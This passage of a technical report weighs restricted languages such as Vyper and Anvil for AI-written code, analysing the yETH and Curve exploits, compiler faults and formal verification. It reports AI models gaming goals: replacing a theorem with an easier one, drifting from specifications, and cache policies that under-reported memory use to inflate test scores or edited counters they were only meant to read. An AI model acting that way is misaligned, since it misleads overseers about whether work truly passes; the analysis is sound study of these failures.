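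The verifier has also accepted unsafe programs. *BeePL* (2025) cites several reports of errors in its logic, some of which led to corrupted kernel memory. One research project added a component that lets the verifier accept more safe programs if the programmer supplies a proof, but *Keel* (2026) reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the code that checks those proofs. Some of these bugs could have let in unsafe programs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that problems can also arise after the verifier approves a program, when the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code or runs it alongside other parts of the system.

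The verifier misses other bugs because nobody designed it to find them. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that uses an AI model to translate old eBPF programs into Rust, a language with stricter checks. In 115 programs, the system fixed 137 places where the code called a kernel function without checking whether the call had failed. A program with this mistake can still end on time and stay within its own memory.

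### Why termination is not correctness

Here is a withdrawal function that passes every check in this section:

```
@external
def withdraw():
    amount: uint256 = self.balances[msg.sender]
    self.balances[msg.sender] = 0
    send(self.treasury, amount)
```

The code has no loops or recursion, so its gas use is easy to bound. It also avoids the usual reentrancy mistake by setting the balance to zero before paying. But it sends the customer's money to the treasury. The code alone doesn't show that this is wrong, because another contract might be meant to do it.

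Even in a language where every program stops, it can be impossible to build a tool that always determines whether a function matches a simple version that everyone trusts. Given any ordinary program Q, we can write a LOOP program that receives a number n, simulates n steps of Q, and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always halts. If Q never stops, it computes the same function as a program that always returns 0, and otherwise the two differ for some n. A tool that could compare any two LOOP programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Two levels of nested loops are enough for this to happen. Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, looked for simpler classes of program where such questions do have a general solution.

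This result doesn't apply to Vyper, because its numbers have a fixed size and its loops have a fixed maximum number of rounds. In principle, a tool could compare two self-contained functions by trying every input. But a function that takes two ordinary 256-bit numbers has 2⁵¹² possible inputs, a number with 155 digits, so no computer will ever try them all. Practical tools instead look for a proof that covers many inputs at once. Bounded loops help because a tool can write out each round of a short loop instead of finding an argument that holds for any number of rounds.

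The tool still needs a specification to prove. For the function above, it might require that after a successful withdrawal, the caller has received exactly the balance recorded for them and the record is zero. The faulty version fails verification immediately. But if the same model wrote the function and the specification, and made the same mistake in both, the proof would succeed and the money would still go to the treasury.

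## How many faults the omissions prevent

Vyper requires a maximum on every loop, which rules out contracts that never stop, but thieves have rarely needed such a contract to steal money. Whether Vyper's restrictions are worth the trouble depends on which other faults they remove and how much money people lose to those faults.

### Nineteen known faults

*Vyper: A Security Comparison with Solidity* (Kaleem, Mavridou and Laszka, 2020) examines how Vyper affects each fault in a published list of 19 found in Solidity contracts. It compares an early test version of Vyper with Solidity 0.6.2.

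| Status in Vyper | Number | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Fully addressed | 3 | Numbers too large for their type, unbounded work, ignored failures of calls |
| Partly addressed | 1 | Reentrancy |
| Not addressed | 3 | Delegate calls to malicious code, ether forced into a contract, payments that one recipient can block |
| Already fixed in Solidity | 3 | Functions left public by accident, uninitialised storage pointers, misnamed constructors |
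| Beyond any language, in the researchers' view | 9 | Among them wrong identity checks, exposed self-destruct functions and secrets stored on a public ledger |

Of the three fully addressed faults, Vyper's omissions prevent only one, unbounded work. The rules on loops and recursion prevent it in a contract's own code. Kaleem and colleagues overstate the protection by also crediting Vyper with preventing it in other contracts that the code calls.

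Vyper's compiler prevents the other two faults by adding checks. These cancel the transaction when a number doesn't fit its type or when a payment or low-level call fails. In Solidity, some low-level calls only return `false` on failure, so a contract whose author forgot to check the result continues as if the money had arrived.

A language can have such checks without being restricted. Solidity added its own overflow checks in version 0.8.0, in December 2020, and kept its modifiers, inheritance and assembly. A count made today would move overflow into the group of faults that both languages address.

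Automatic cancellation can also do harm. Suppose a contract pays 50 recipients in one transaction, and one of them is a contract that refuses the money. The refusal cancels all 50 payments, so a recipient can deliberately block the others. Solidity authors could catch the failure and continue, but Vyper in 2020 had no way to handle it. In either language, authors can avoid the problem by letting each recipient collect their own money.

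Vyper's lack of modifiers, inheritance and overloading prevents none of the 19 faults. Those omissions are meant to help readers, and a list of fault types can't measure whether readers catch more mistakes.

The researchers judge that no language could prevent nearly half the faults on the list. This is clearly right for some of them. If a function lets a stranger withdraw money, the compiler can't determine that the stranger has no right to it. But other faults in this group look easier to prevent. Both languages offer `tx.origin`, the account that started the whole chain of calls, as well as `msg.sender`. If a wallet uses `tx.origin` to recognise its owner, an attacker can trick the owner into calling a malicious contract, which can then call the wallet and pass the check. Kaleem and colleagues blame the programmer's poor understanding of Ethereum, but a language without `tx.origin` would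 make the mistake impossible.

The paper lists ten notable incidents and gives amounts in ether for nine of them. It doesn't add up losses by type of fault, but a rough count from these amounts gives a total of about 4.27 million ether. The DAO theft, a reentrancy attack, makes up 84% of the total, and two access control failures in Parity's wallets make up another 15%. Overflows, unbounded work and ignored failures together come to about 3,400 ether, less than 0.1%.

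The exact percentages mean little because the list is short, one theft dominates it, and it gives no amount for an overflow attack on a token called BEC. Still, they count against the second premise, that the faults a restricted language removes make up a large share of the harm. Removing contracts' ability to delete themselves, which Vyper allowed in 2020, would have prevented more of the harm than the omissions its designers did make. In one of the Parity incidents, someone deleted a contract that many wallets relied on, which froze about 500,000 ether. This authority restriction would have covered about 12% of the total.

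### The theft from the yETH pool

On 30 November 2025, an attacker took about $9 million from a pool belonging to Yearn Finance, which runs investment products on Ethereum. Yearn had launched the pool in September 2023, according to Protos' *Yearn hacker loses $2.4M of $9M loot as tokens burned from wallet*. The pool was written in Vyper. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Yearn yETH Smart Contracts* (2023), an audit from before the launch, lists the source file as `Pool.vy` and the compiler as Vyper 0.3.7.

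The pool held eight tokens, each representing ether that someone had locked up to earn rewards. People deposited these tokens and received yETH, a share in the pool. The contract calculated how many shares should exist, a number called D, from the contents of the pool:

D_new = (A·σ − D·π) / (A − 1)

A is a constant, 450, and σ is the total value of the tokens, measured in ether. π equals 1 when every token has its planned share of the pool and grows as the mix drifts from that target. For a balanced pool worth 1,000 ether, the formula gives (450,000 − 1,000) / 449 = 1,000, so D doesn't change. In a lopsided pool, the larger π lowers the result, and depositors get fewer shares.

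Because π itself depends on D, the contract multiplied π by (D_new / D)⁸ after each round and ran the formula again until D settled. It gave up after 255 rounds, so the loop had the fixed maximum that Vyper requires. The author wrote the formula with Vyper's unchecked functions:

```
sp = unsafe_div(unsafe_sub(l, unsafe_mul(s, r)), d)
```

In this line, `l` is A·σ, `s` is D, `r` is π and `d` is A − 1.

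The attacker first borrowed thousands of tokens in flash loans, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker then repeatedly withdrew all eight tokens in proportion and deposited only five, which reduced the pool's holdings of the other three by more than 98%. Yearn designed the pool to reject deposits that pushed any token too far from its target. But *Yearn Finance Exploit Analysis (Nov'25)* (ainta, 2025) points out that the code skipped this check for every token whose deposit was zero, including the three that were running out.

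A large deposit then broke the calculation. D rose from about 2,510 to 10,900 in the first round, then fell to 1.9 in the second. The contract therefore multiplied π by 1.9/10,900 eight times. The result was far below the smallest number the contract could represent, so the division rounded it down to zero.

With π at zero, the penalty for a lopsided pool disappeared and the contract issued too many shares. The figures in BlockSec's *#5 Yearn Finance Incident* imply that the attacker deposited tokens worth about 8,160 ether and that the number of shares rose by about 8,410. The attacker then withdrew zero shares, which made the contract recalculate π from the real balances, and updated one token's exchange rate, which made it recalculate D. The contract removed the surplus by destroying shares held in a separate staking contract and left the attacker's alone, so the attacker could withdraw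 more than they had deposited. After three such cycles, the pool had lost about $8.1 million.

By this point the attacker held about 10,480 shares, while the contract's total was about 10,100, because the contract never compared its total with the token's ledger. Redeeming 10,100 shares brought the total to zero. That withdrawal divided zero by zero, which would have failed with Vyper's ordinary division. *Codex transcript 019ddf0c yETH exploit analysis* (banteg, 2026), a conversation with an AI model about the code, explains that the pool used `unsafe_div`, which returns zero.

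The contract treated the next deposit into the empty pool as its first ever and skipped the limits on the mix. The attacker deposited one unit each of seven tokens and nine units of the eighth, where a unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token. This made σ equal to 16 and π about 913. D also started at 16, so the top of the formula was

450 × 16 − 16 × 913 = 7,200 − 14,608 = −7,408.

The contract's numbers can't be negative. Vyper's ordinary subtraction would have cancelled the transaction when the result fell below zero, but `unsafe_sub` wraps round from zero to the largest number that fits, so the result had 78 digits. After the division and further rounds, the contract issued about 2.35 × 10³⁸ yETH to the attacker, who sold some of it in a separate Curve pool for a profit of about $0.9 million.

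Yearn recovered 857 of the 3,157 ether lost, according to 0xPickles (2025), in *YIP-90*, a plan to compensate depositors that Yearn's voters approved.

### The limits that the pool lacked

BlockSec attributes most of the loss to "unsafe arithmetic", a term it uses for both the rounding and the wrapped subtraction. The term fits the $0.9 million but is misleading for the $8.1 million, because Vyper's ordinary integer division also rounds down. π would still have reached zero if the code had used checked operators throughout. The escape hatches therefore explain about a tenth of the loss.

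Limits on the pool's state could have stopped both parts. BlockSec recommends rejecting any calculation in which π falls to zero or D jumps by orders of magnitude, and enforcing the limits on the mix for all tokens. It also recommends permanently closing the first-deposit branch once a pool has opened. That last measure would not be enough, because ainta made the subtraction go negative in a simulation of the real pool without ever emptying it, and minted a similar number of shares. BlockSec states that the subtraction can go negative only in an emptied pool.

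Yearn's own post-mortem also attributes the exploit to more than the subtraction. According to a summary reposted by MEXC (2025), lopsided deposits pushed the calculation into a state it wasn't built to handle. BlockSec reports that the post-mortem lists five causes, including that deposits and withdrawals updated π differently. In *The $9M yETH Exploit*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) instead blamed old balances that the contract had failed to clear. That doesn't fit the figures, since σ was 16 in the final step, exactly the size of the new deposit.

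The project's founding rules specified that the pool should issue yETH at a 1:1 ratio to the ether value of the tokens deposited, according to a depositor who quoted them in *yETH Exploit Discussion*, a thread on Yearn's forum. A check of this rule would have rejected the deposit that produced about 250 excess shares. It would also have rejected some honest deposits, because the formula rewards people who bring a lopsided pool back towards its target. The contract's author would have had to decide how large a reward was reasonable, whatever the programming language.

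Vyper's design should at least have helped reviewers, since a search for `unsafe_` leads straight to the formula. ChainSecurity's auditors studied it and quoted in their report the division that later rounded π to zero, but they objected only that the starting value was inefficient. They found no faults of high or critical severity, although they urged Yearn to test the system much more. The AI model in banteg's transcript did little better at first. When asked for a fatal fault, it proposed several others and reached the subtraction only after a hint that the mathematics could break. The unchecked operations were easy to find, but it was hard to work out which sequence of deposits would make them dangerous.

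Solidity programmers have the same difficulty. Earlier that month, attackers had used a rounding fault to take more than $100 million from Balancer, an exchange whose contracts are written in Solidity. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that when the firm audited Balancer in 2021, the industry didn't consider rounding a significant risk. Attackers can profit from a one-unit error that looks harmless in a test if the pool holds very little.

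### Comparing contracts in use

In November 2025, attackers stole more than $100 million from contracts written in Solidity and $9 million from contracts written in Vyper. We can learn almost nothing about either language from these totals, because the attackers took most of the money in both cases by exploiting rounding.

Longer tallies have the same weakness and others. Programmers who choose Vyper may already care more than most about security, in which case their contracts would be safer in any language. Many of them also build exchanges, where the arithmetic is harder than in a simple token. Longer contracts have more places to go wrong, and Vyper's old one-file rule discouraged them. Attackers also prefer contracts that hold a lot of money, so a contract may have escaped theft because it is sound or because it holds very little.

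Vyper's record is also hard to average because so much of the money in Vyper contracts was in Curve. One bad month, such as July 2023, when thieves exploited a compiler fault, can outweigh years of ordinary use. Kaleem and colleagues didn't study faults peculiar to Vyper, partly because they had too few cases. A fairer test would follow the same programmers as they switch languages while working on the same product.

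### Rust in Android

Google has done something close to that test with Android. Much of Android's low-level code is in C and C++, in which a faulty program can read or overwrite memory it shouldn't access. Rust prevents this except inside blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`. Google's engineers have written a growing share of new low-level code in Rust and left most of the old code unchanged.

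*Rust in Android*, which Google published in November 2025, reports that engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years. The code was not assigned to languages at random, and people have had far longer to find faults in the old code. But even if the C and C++ figure were ten times too high, the true rate would still be 500 times the Rust rate.

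Google ran a more tightly controlled comparison of how often engineers had to withdraw Rust and C++ changes after accepting them. It included only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and compared changes of similar size. Engineers withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. They may still have kept C++ for the more awkward jobs, so the choice of language may not explain the whole difference.

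Android provides much stronger evidence than Vyper that removing a construct removes its faults. It also shows why the choice of construct matters. In 2019, memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, so a language that prevented them was bound to make a large difference. By 2025 their share had fallen below 20%. No single construct that Vyper omits accounted for nearly as large a share of the money stolen from smart contracts. Anyone designing a restricted language for AI models would need to know which faults in AI-written code do the most damage, and whether those faults depend on any construct.

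### Vyper's falling share

Rust has spread through Android, but Vyper's share of the money in decentralised finance had fallen to 2.2% by the start of 2024 and was about 1% late that year. Programmers still use Vyper. ChainSecurity's *AMM + LT Hardening & YBLendingOracle* (July 2026) reviews contracts written in Vyper 0.4.3 for Yield Basis. But Yield Basis comes from the founder of Curve, so it is weak evidence that the language has reached new users.

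Vyper's restrictions were probably not the main reason its share fell, because the language was at least as restrictive in August 2020, when its share was 30%, and its developers have relaxed several rules since. The early share depended heavily on Curve, at a time when decentralised finance was small, so it could fall simply because Solidity projects grew faster. It fell further when Curve lost money and customers after the thefts of 2023.

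The restrictions may still have caused some of the fall indirectly. The one-file rule held back large projects, and the module system that replaced it arrived only after most of the fall. Vyper also has fewer libraries, tools and experienced auditors than Solidity. A team willing to give up inheritance might still choose Solidity for those reasons, and each team that does gives developers less reason to build tools for Vyper.

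## Trust in the compiler

The Vyper compiler adds an overflow check to `a + b`, so the author doesn't have to write one. Reviewers can stop looking for missing checks, but only if they trust the compiler to insert every one correctly. The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For Vyper's overflow checks, it is mainly the compiler and the software that runs the EVM. If a contract imports its ownership check from a module, the guarantee that only the owner can withdraw money also depends on that module.

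A restriction therefore moves trust from each program to the tools that all the programs share. A company with a thousand programs in a permissive language has to trust each one separately. With a restricted language, it can trust one compiler to provide the same protection, and can examine that compiler far more closely than any single program. But if the compiler implements the protection incorrectly, all thousand programs have the same vulnerability.

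In 2019, auditors at Consensys Diligence published a small Vyper contract that exploited a compiler bug. Its `__default__` function, which should run when someone sends ether without naming a function, accepts 1 ETH and pays out the contract's whole balance. If the contract already holds 1 ETH, a caller who sends 1 ETH seems certain to get 2 back. Another function, `blockHashAskewLimitary`, sends the whole balance to the owner. The compiler identifies each function by a four-byte number calculated from its name and argument types. For `blockHashAskewLimitary` that number is zero, and the compiled code treated a call that named no function as a call to function zero. Anyone who sent 1 ETH hoping to get 2 back therefore paid the owner instead. Because the bug was in the compiler, a reviewer could have studied the source code closely without finding the trap.

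### Two functions and two locks

The compiler fault that thieves exploited in July 2023 was in Vyper's protection against reentrancy, in which a contract receives a second call before it has finished the first. Vyper has had this protection, the `@nonreentrant` lock, since one of its earliest releases. The programmer who locks a function gives the lock a name, called a key. The lock is a storage slot, a numbered place in the contract's permanent data. The function cancels the transaction if the slot is already set. Otherwise it sets the slot, does its work and clears the slot.

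Functions with the same key should share one slot, so that nobody inside one of them can enter another. Curve's pools relied on this:

```
@external
@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...):

@external
@nonreentrant("lock")
def remove_liquidity(...):
```

People use the first function to deposit tokens in exchange for shares in the pool, and the second to return shares for tokens. Chen, in *Vyper hack timeline*, reproduces part of one pool's compiled code, which amounts to this:

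```
add_liquidity:
    if slot 0 is set: cancel
    set slot 0

remove_liquidity:
    if slot 2 is set: cancel
    set slot 2
```

Each function had its own lock, which had no effect on the other function. Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, ran the attack on the real bytecode in a simulated EVM, with the attacker starting with all 2,000 of the pool's shares and returning 200.

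| Step | Recorded total | Attacker's shares |
|---|---|---|
| `remove_liquidity` sets slot 2, reads the total and sends ether | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The ether triggers the attacker's code, which calls `add_liquidity`. Slot 0 is clear, so the pool issues 106 shares | 2,106 | 2,106 |
| `remove_liquidity` resumes, cancels 200 shares and records the old total minus 200 | 1,800 | 1,906 |

The attacker now has 106 more shares than the recorded total. A pool pays for each share as a fraction of that total, so it overpays for every share when the total is too low.

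### How the shared lock disappeared

Early versions of the compiler handled keys correctly. Vyper's post-mortem, written with the security firm Omniscia, traces the fault to a rebuild of the compiler that began in 2018. The developers wanted one part to analyse the source code and another to generate bytecode, and they made the change piece by piece while also adding features.

In version 0.2.13, Vyper's developers made the new part of the compiler assign storage slots to ordinary variables, but the old part still assigned them to locks. The two parts counted slots differently because only the new one reserved a slot for each `HashMap`. Version 0.2.14 was meant to correct the calculation, but a user upgrading Yearn's vault contract found that the contract's tests failed. The lock and the vault's management fee were in the same slot, so each could overwrite the other. The developers withdrew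 both versions.

For 0.2.15, released in July 2021, Vyper's developers moved the locks into the new part as well and put them ahead of the variables, which ended the overlap. But when they removed the old code, they also deleted the check for whether a key already had a slot. The replacement gave every locked function the next free slot, whatever its key. Versions 0.2.16 and 0.3.0 had the same fault. Every test passed because Vyper's test suite had no case in which one locked function called another with the same key.

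The developers fixed the fault in version 0.3.1, in November 2021, without realising how serious it was. They had noticed unused slots and described the problem as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". Their first patch made the compiler crash on contracts that used a key twice. A second patch completed the fix and added the missing test. Nobody warned the projects whose contracts were already live. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-5824-cm3x-3c38* (2023), appeared on 9 August 2023, twenty months after the fix and ten days after the thefts.

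Reading a pool's source code couldn't have revealed the fault, because the source was correct. Both functions named the same key, so under the language's rules they should have shared one lock. The compiler can print a list of a contract's storage slots, but the list showed only one slot per key because each new entry overwrote the previous one. To find the fault, a reviewer had to examine the bytecode or try the attack.

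The other fix for reentrancy, updating the records before sending ether, would have stopped the attack even with the lock broken. According to the post-mortem, some contracts can't do this because they need the result of an outside call before they know what to record. But a built-in lock also gives programmers less reason to update the records first when they could.

### The thefts of 30 July 2023

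Three of the robbed pools shared one copy of the faulty code. Each was a 45-byte contract that passed every call to the same implementation, which had gone live less than three days after the release of Vyper 0.2.15. According to Baek, attackers took about $37 million from these three pools.

Chen helped with the emergency response. The first pool lost its money at about 13:00 UTC. Investigators decompiled its code, saw the two slots, and confirmed the fault with a test contract of two nearly empty functions. They identified the affected versions about two hours after the first suspicions, but by about 15:00 thieves had emptied two more pools. The group then began preparing to attack a fourth pool itself, to take the money before thieves could and return it. As rumours spread, it published the list of affected versions at about 16:00. A thief reached the fourth pool at about 19:00, five minutes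 after a second rescue attack was ready. Chen estimates that another half hour could have saved $18 million, and suspects that publishing the versions early made the rescue harder. When contracts share a fault and nobody can change their code, warning every owner also alerts thieves.

Published loss figures for the Curve hack vary partly because people stopped counting at different points. The security firm Halborn estimates that attackers took about $70 million and that returns from rescuers and trading bots reduced the loss to about $52 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) had already reported $52 million the day after the hack. ForkLog's *Curve has returned 70% of funds stolen in last week’s hack* gives a first estimate of $47 million and a later one of $61.7 million. CoinDesk (2023) reports that by 7 August the security company PeckShield put the theft at more than $73 million, about 73%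 of which had been returned. Kirui (2023), in *Curve Finance Recovers over 70% of Hacked Funds*, puts the returned amount at $53 million, which leaves a final loss of about $20 million. The often-quoted $52 million therefore falls between the amount the attackers took and the victims' final loss.

### Shared faults and shared repairs

If every contract author had written their own lock, some would have made mistakes, and a thief would have had to find each mistake separately. The compiler fault let thieves use the same method against every vulnerable contract. According to ForkLog, the fault put more than 450 pools at risk.

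On the other hand, developers have to fix a compiler fault only once, and every program they compile afterwards benefits. This advantage is much smaller on Ethereum, because existing contracts keep their old bytecode. A company that found such a fault in the compiler for its AI-written services could recompile them all, perhaps in an afternoon. It would still need a record of which compiler version produced each program, and someone would have to recognise that the fault was urgent, which Vyper's developers failed to do for twenty months with a fault in their own compiler.

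The number of people who check the compiler matters too. Consensys Diligence argued in 2019 that Solidity had an advantage over Vyper because heavy use had exposed many of its faults. ChainSecurity's *Vyper reentrancy post-mortem (July 2023 Curve exploit)* notes that the firm, which has advised Vyper on security, never reviewed the affected versions. A later grant report from Vyper mentions salaries for four core contributors. A new restricted language for AI models would start with the same disadvantage. Its designers could avoid this by enforcing the restrictions on an existing language and keeping that language's well-tested compiler.

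After the thefts, Vyper's developers announced a public audit competition, rewards for finding faults in any version, and reviews of old versions that still protected large sums. GitLab's *CVE-2023-42441* (September 2023) described another fault in the lock. A function marked `@nonreentrant("")`, with an empty key, compiled without a lock. A reviewer could at least see the empty key in the source code, but would have to know that it was a problem.

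Chen disagrees with people who concluded that Vyper needed formal verification. Chen argues that a unit test, which runs a small piece of code and compares the result with the expected one, could have caught the 2023 fault, and doubts that formal verification is as useful for a fairly simple compiler that does little optimisation. The test that the developers added in version 0.3.1 supports the argument about unit tests. But a test only helps if somebody thinks to write it, and nobody thought of this one until three faulty versions had been released. Chen's doubt about formal verification is also less persuasive now, because Vyper's developers are working on a new back end that optimises code more heavily.

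### Deep verification

Vyper's developers now want to prove the compiler correct as well as test it. Their documentation, Vyper's *Deep Verification*, starts from the fact that most proofs about contracts cover only one layer of the system. Someone may prove that a contract's source code never pays out more than it holds, but take it on trust that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the EVM runs the result as expected. Deep verification means proving as many of these links as possible:

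1. The source code has the desired property, according to a formal semantics of Vyper. A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every program in a language does.
2. The compiler always produces bytecode that does what the source code does.
3. The bytecode behaves as a formal semantics of the EVM predicts.

Trying to prove the second link would have exposed the lock fault if the semantics of Vyper specified that functions with the same key share a lock. If the semantics had omitted keys, the proof could have succeeded despite the fault.

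The Verifereum project has written semantics for both languages in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its *Vyper-HOL* covers a subset of Vyper. According to Baek, the project's EVM model passes 17,129 of 17,423 official tests. *Formal Verification and the Holy Grail of Software Correctness* (Cooper, April 2026) presents the Vyper model as the basis for a fully verified compiler. According to the documentation, authors can already prove properties of source code, but work on the compiler proof continues, and no widely used contract language has the complete chain. None of the verified Ethereum compilers that Baek surveyed in October compiled Vyper.

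*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2026) builds such a chain for another language, Dafny, in which programmers state what their code should do. It connects Dafny to CakeML, a compiler that had already been proved correct, so what programmers prove about their source code also holds for the machine code.

A compiler's proof of correctness is harder to maintain when the compiler changes every few weeks. *A Layered Certifying Compiler Architecture* (2025) proposes leaving the compiler unproved and having a separate program certify each run by checking that the output matches the input. This would have suited Vyper in 2021, when its developers were rebuilding the compiler. A certifier that checked the rule about keys would have rejected the Curve pools' bytecode before anyone deposited money in the pools.

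Baek removes the need to trust the compiler by proving theorems about the bytecode. For a later Curve pool, compiled with Vyper 0.3.7, Baek proved that during a call to any of five functions that change the pool, nobody can enter any of the seven functions that share its lock, whatever code other contracts run. The proof relies on a model of the EVM, the small core of the proof checker Lean, and the assumption that no hash the pool computes is exactly zero, which is extremely unlikely. It covers only one pool's code, while a proof of the compiler would cover every contract compiled with it afterwards.

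### Proofs written by AI models

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. AI agents wrote Baek's in fifteen days, adding about 236,000 lines covering eight contracts to an existing system. Baek directed them for an estimated 60 to 75 hours.

In July 2026, the investment firm Paradigm announced a compiler that AI models had written and proved correct. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* says that no human read or wrote a line of the code, and that the work would have cost about $150,000 at list prices. The finished part translates Yul, an intermediate language used by Solidity's compiler, into bytecode, but Paradigm has not yet built the part that translates Solidity into Yul. One reason it gives is that Solidity has no formal semantics. This is wrong, because *Isabelle/Solidity* provides one, and its developers updated it in May.

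Paradigm's theorem guarantees that the bytecode gives the same outputs as the Yul program, but not that it uses a predictable amount of gas. In tests, the compiler produced almost three times as much bytecode as Solidity's own compiler. A gas limit calculated from the source code could therefore be wrong even though the compiler is proved correct. The theorem also allows the compiler to fail on a valid program, which inconveniences the programmer but puts no money at risk because there is no contract to deploy.

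Buterin (2026), in the May essay *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, proposes that models write code directly in assembly for speed, along with a proof that it behaves exactly like a slower version in a readable language. People would study only the readable version. This partly answers Seemann's objection to machine code, since nobody would have to judge the security of a black box by testing it. It also weakens the case for restricting the language in which models write. With such a proof, the model could use any construct, and only the language of the readable version would need to be simple.

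Buterin doesn't expect proofs to remove every fault. The essay describes CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. In 2011, researchers found that it could produce an instruction with a number too large for its space. The proof rested on the assumption that the next tool in the chain would catch such numbers. In other cases, developers had proved only part of a program and the fault was in the rest, or they had forgotten to state an important property. Buterin therefore treats proofs, tests and type systems as ways of stating the same intention several times, so that a computer can find where the statements conflict.

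Buterin would also leave most software unproved and run it with only the permissions it needs, around a small core that people make as secure as they can. In this report's terms, that is an authority restriction on most AI-written code, enforced by a trusted base small enough to prove.

A proof checker makes it safe to accept proofs from an untrustworthy author. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof to a certificate that a small trusted program can check, regardless of whether a person or an AI produced it. But checking a proof doesn't show that the theorem is the one people wanted. Buterin reports that a model once replaced the statement it had to prove with an easier one. Paradigm's engineers had to keep deciding which changes to the specification were acceptable, because models left to decide tended to drift or to game the goal. Baek found that an early theorem about an exchange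 could match the answers from other contracts to the wrong calls, and so use the wrong balances. Baek corrected it, but knows of no reliable way to rule out similar mistakes, and read the definitions behind the main theorems only a few levels down.

In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) suggests starting with programming languages whose definition takes a few pages instead of tens of thousands, so that anyone interested can compare the definition with what they know. Making the definition easier to check is a reason to leave out constructs even if no human reads the programs. Vyper has no inheritance, for example, so its semantics needs no rules about which parent's function takes precedence, and people have less to check before they rely on a proof. Each construct that Vyper's developers have since added, such as modules, makes the definition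 longer.

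## Restricted languages for AI models

A language can be much smaller than Vyper if its programs have only one job. Anvil, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin designed for AI models, has no arrays, and its programs can't keep data between runs. In one of the closest tests of Vyper's approach on AI authors, *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2027) compared models that wrote in Anvil with models that could write almost anything.

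Anvil programs are heuristics, or rules of thumb, for managing a computer's resources. A cache, for example, keeps copies of recently used items in fast memory. When it fills, a heuristic called a cache policy decides which item to drop. The simplest policy, FIFO, drops whichever item arrived first. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 policies on 106 recordings of disk traffic from different customers, and none was best on even half of them. A company might therefore want a separate policy for each customer. A model could write them cheaply, but people wouldn't have time to review them all.

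### Too much freedom and too little

The researchers first ran the model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a coding agent that could freely read and edit the code of a cache simulator. It produced ten policies in separate attempts. Four changed counters that a policy is only supposed to read. Another could free the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The tests missed this bug because they used only one of the simulator's two ways of removing items.

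In a simpler set-up, the model wrote policies in a loop and received their test scores as feedback. Several of these policies, including the best, reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per item when they used up to 40. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether the cache had room, so it let in more items than the cache could really hold, and the policies' scores were too high.

These policies did improve on FIFO, but it is hard to tell by how much, so the finding about the faults is firmer. The paper's main text reports a gain of 0.2% to 23% for the best agent-written policy, depending on the recording, while an appendix reports 36% to 47% for the agent's policies.

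The researchers then tried the opposite approach, in which an existing policy picked eight items and the model's code could only choose which of them to drop. None of the resulting programs had a memory fault, but they barely improved on the existing policy. One version started from LRU, a common policy that drops the item that has gone unused for longest. It reduced cache misses by at most 7.76% compared with FIFO, while LRU alone reduced them by 7.53%.

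### What Anvil leaves out

Vulcan, the system that uses Anvil, gives the model more freedom than this, but much less than it would have with the whole simulator. Developers write the code that collects data, decides when a policy runs and carries out its decisions. The model writes a function that returns a number. Depending on the task, the number is either a setting, such as how many servers to run, or a score for ranking candidates, such as the items in a cache. The model can also use statistics, such as moving averages, from a library that people wrote.

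The function has to be in Anvil, which has numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a limit and a few mathematical functions. Anvil has no recursion or unbounded loops. It also lacks pointers (variables that hold a memory address), arrays and other containers, and any way to request memory while the program runs. Three properties follow for every program that the compiler accepts:

- **Memory safety.** The program can't read or write memory that doesn't belong to it, or free memory twice, because it has no pointers or arrays.
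- **No leaks.** Its memory use can't keep growing, because it can't request memory or keep data between calls.
- **Termination.** It always stops, for the same reason that a Vyper contract's own code does.

These limits still leave room for useful programs. For the job of renting cloud computers, the model wrote a rule for recognising when cheap machines are scarce. In simplified form, it looks like this:

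```
run = 0
longest = 0
for i from 0 to 17:
    if cheap_machine_available(i):
        run = run + 1
        longest = max(longest, run)
    else:
        run = 0
scarce = (share < 0.35) or (share < 0.5 and longest < threshold)
```

Here `share` is the fraction of time that cheap machines have been available. The loop looks back over 18 moments to find the longest unbroken stretch of availability. The program can't store this history, so it calls a library function to get it.

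An Anvil program may call outside functions written in C or C++, and Anvil's three guaranteed properties hold only if those functions have them too. The code that must be trusted includes about 3,500 lines of library code, an Anvil compiler of similar size, and the ordinary C compiler that does the final translation. Dwivedula and colleagues argue that trusting this code is manageable because people have to review the library only once, however many policies use it.

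The three properties don't cover arithmetic. Anvil programs are translated into C, where dividing a whole number by zero usually crashes the program. The properties don't cover speed either. Vulcan's cache policies took about 13 times as long to run as FIFO, and the search had a time limit to discourage slow policies.

### How well the restricted programs worked

Cloud companies rent out spare computers, called spot instances, for as little as one eleventh of the normal price, but they can take them back at any moment. A job with a deadline needs a scheduler to decide when to use a spot instance, when to pay full price and when to wait. Dwivedula and colleagues compared Vulcan's restricted search with ADRS, an earlier approach in which the model may edit the whole scheduler. Both used the same models and 100 rounds of search. Over 21,600 simulated jobs, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average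 of $7.12 per job compared with a simple rule, about 1.7 times the $4.31 saved by the best scheduler from ADRS.

The researchers suggest that Vulcan did better because the model had fewer things to change, so every attempt went into the decision itself. That is plausible, but the paper describes only one search of each kind, and the results of such searches vary a lot, so some of Vulcan's lead could be luck. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, ran 52 searches for programs to control a steel mill. Only one search found the best program, which scored 55.5, and half of the searches never got much above 30.

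The rest of the results are more modest.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
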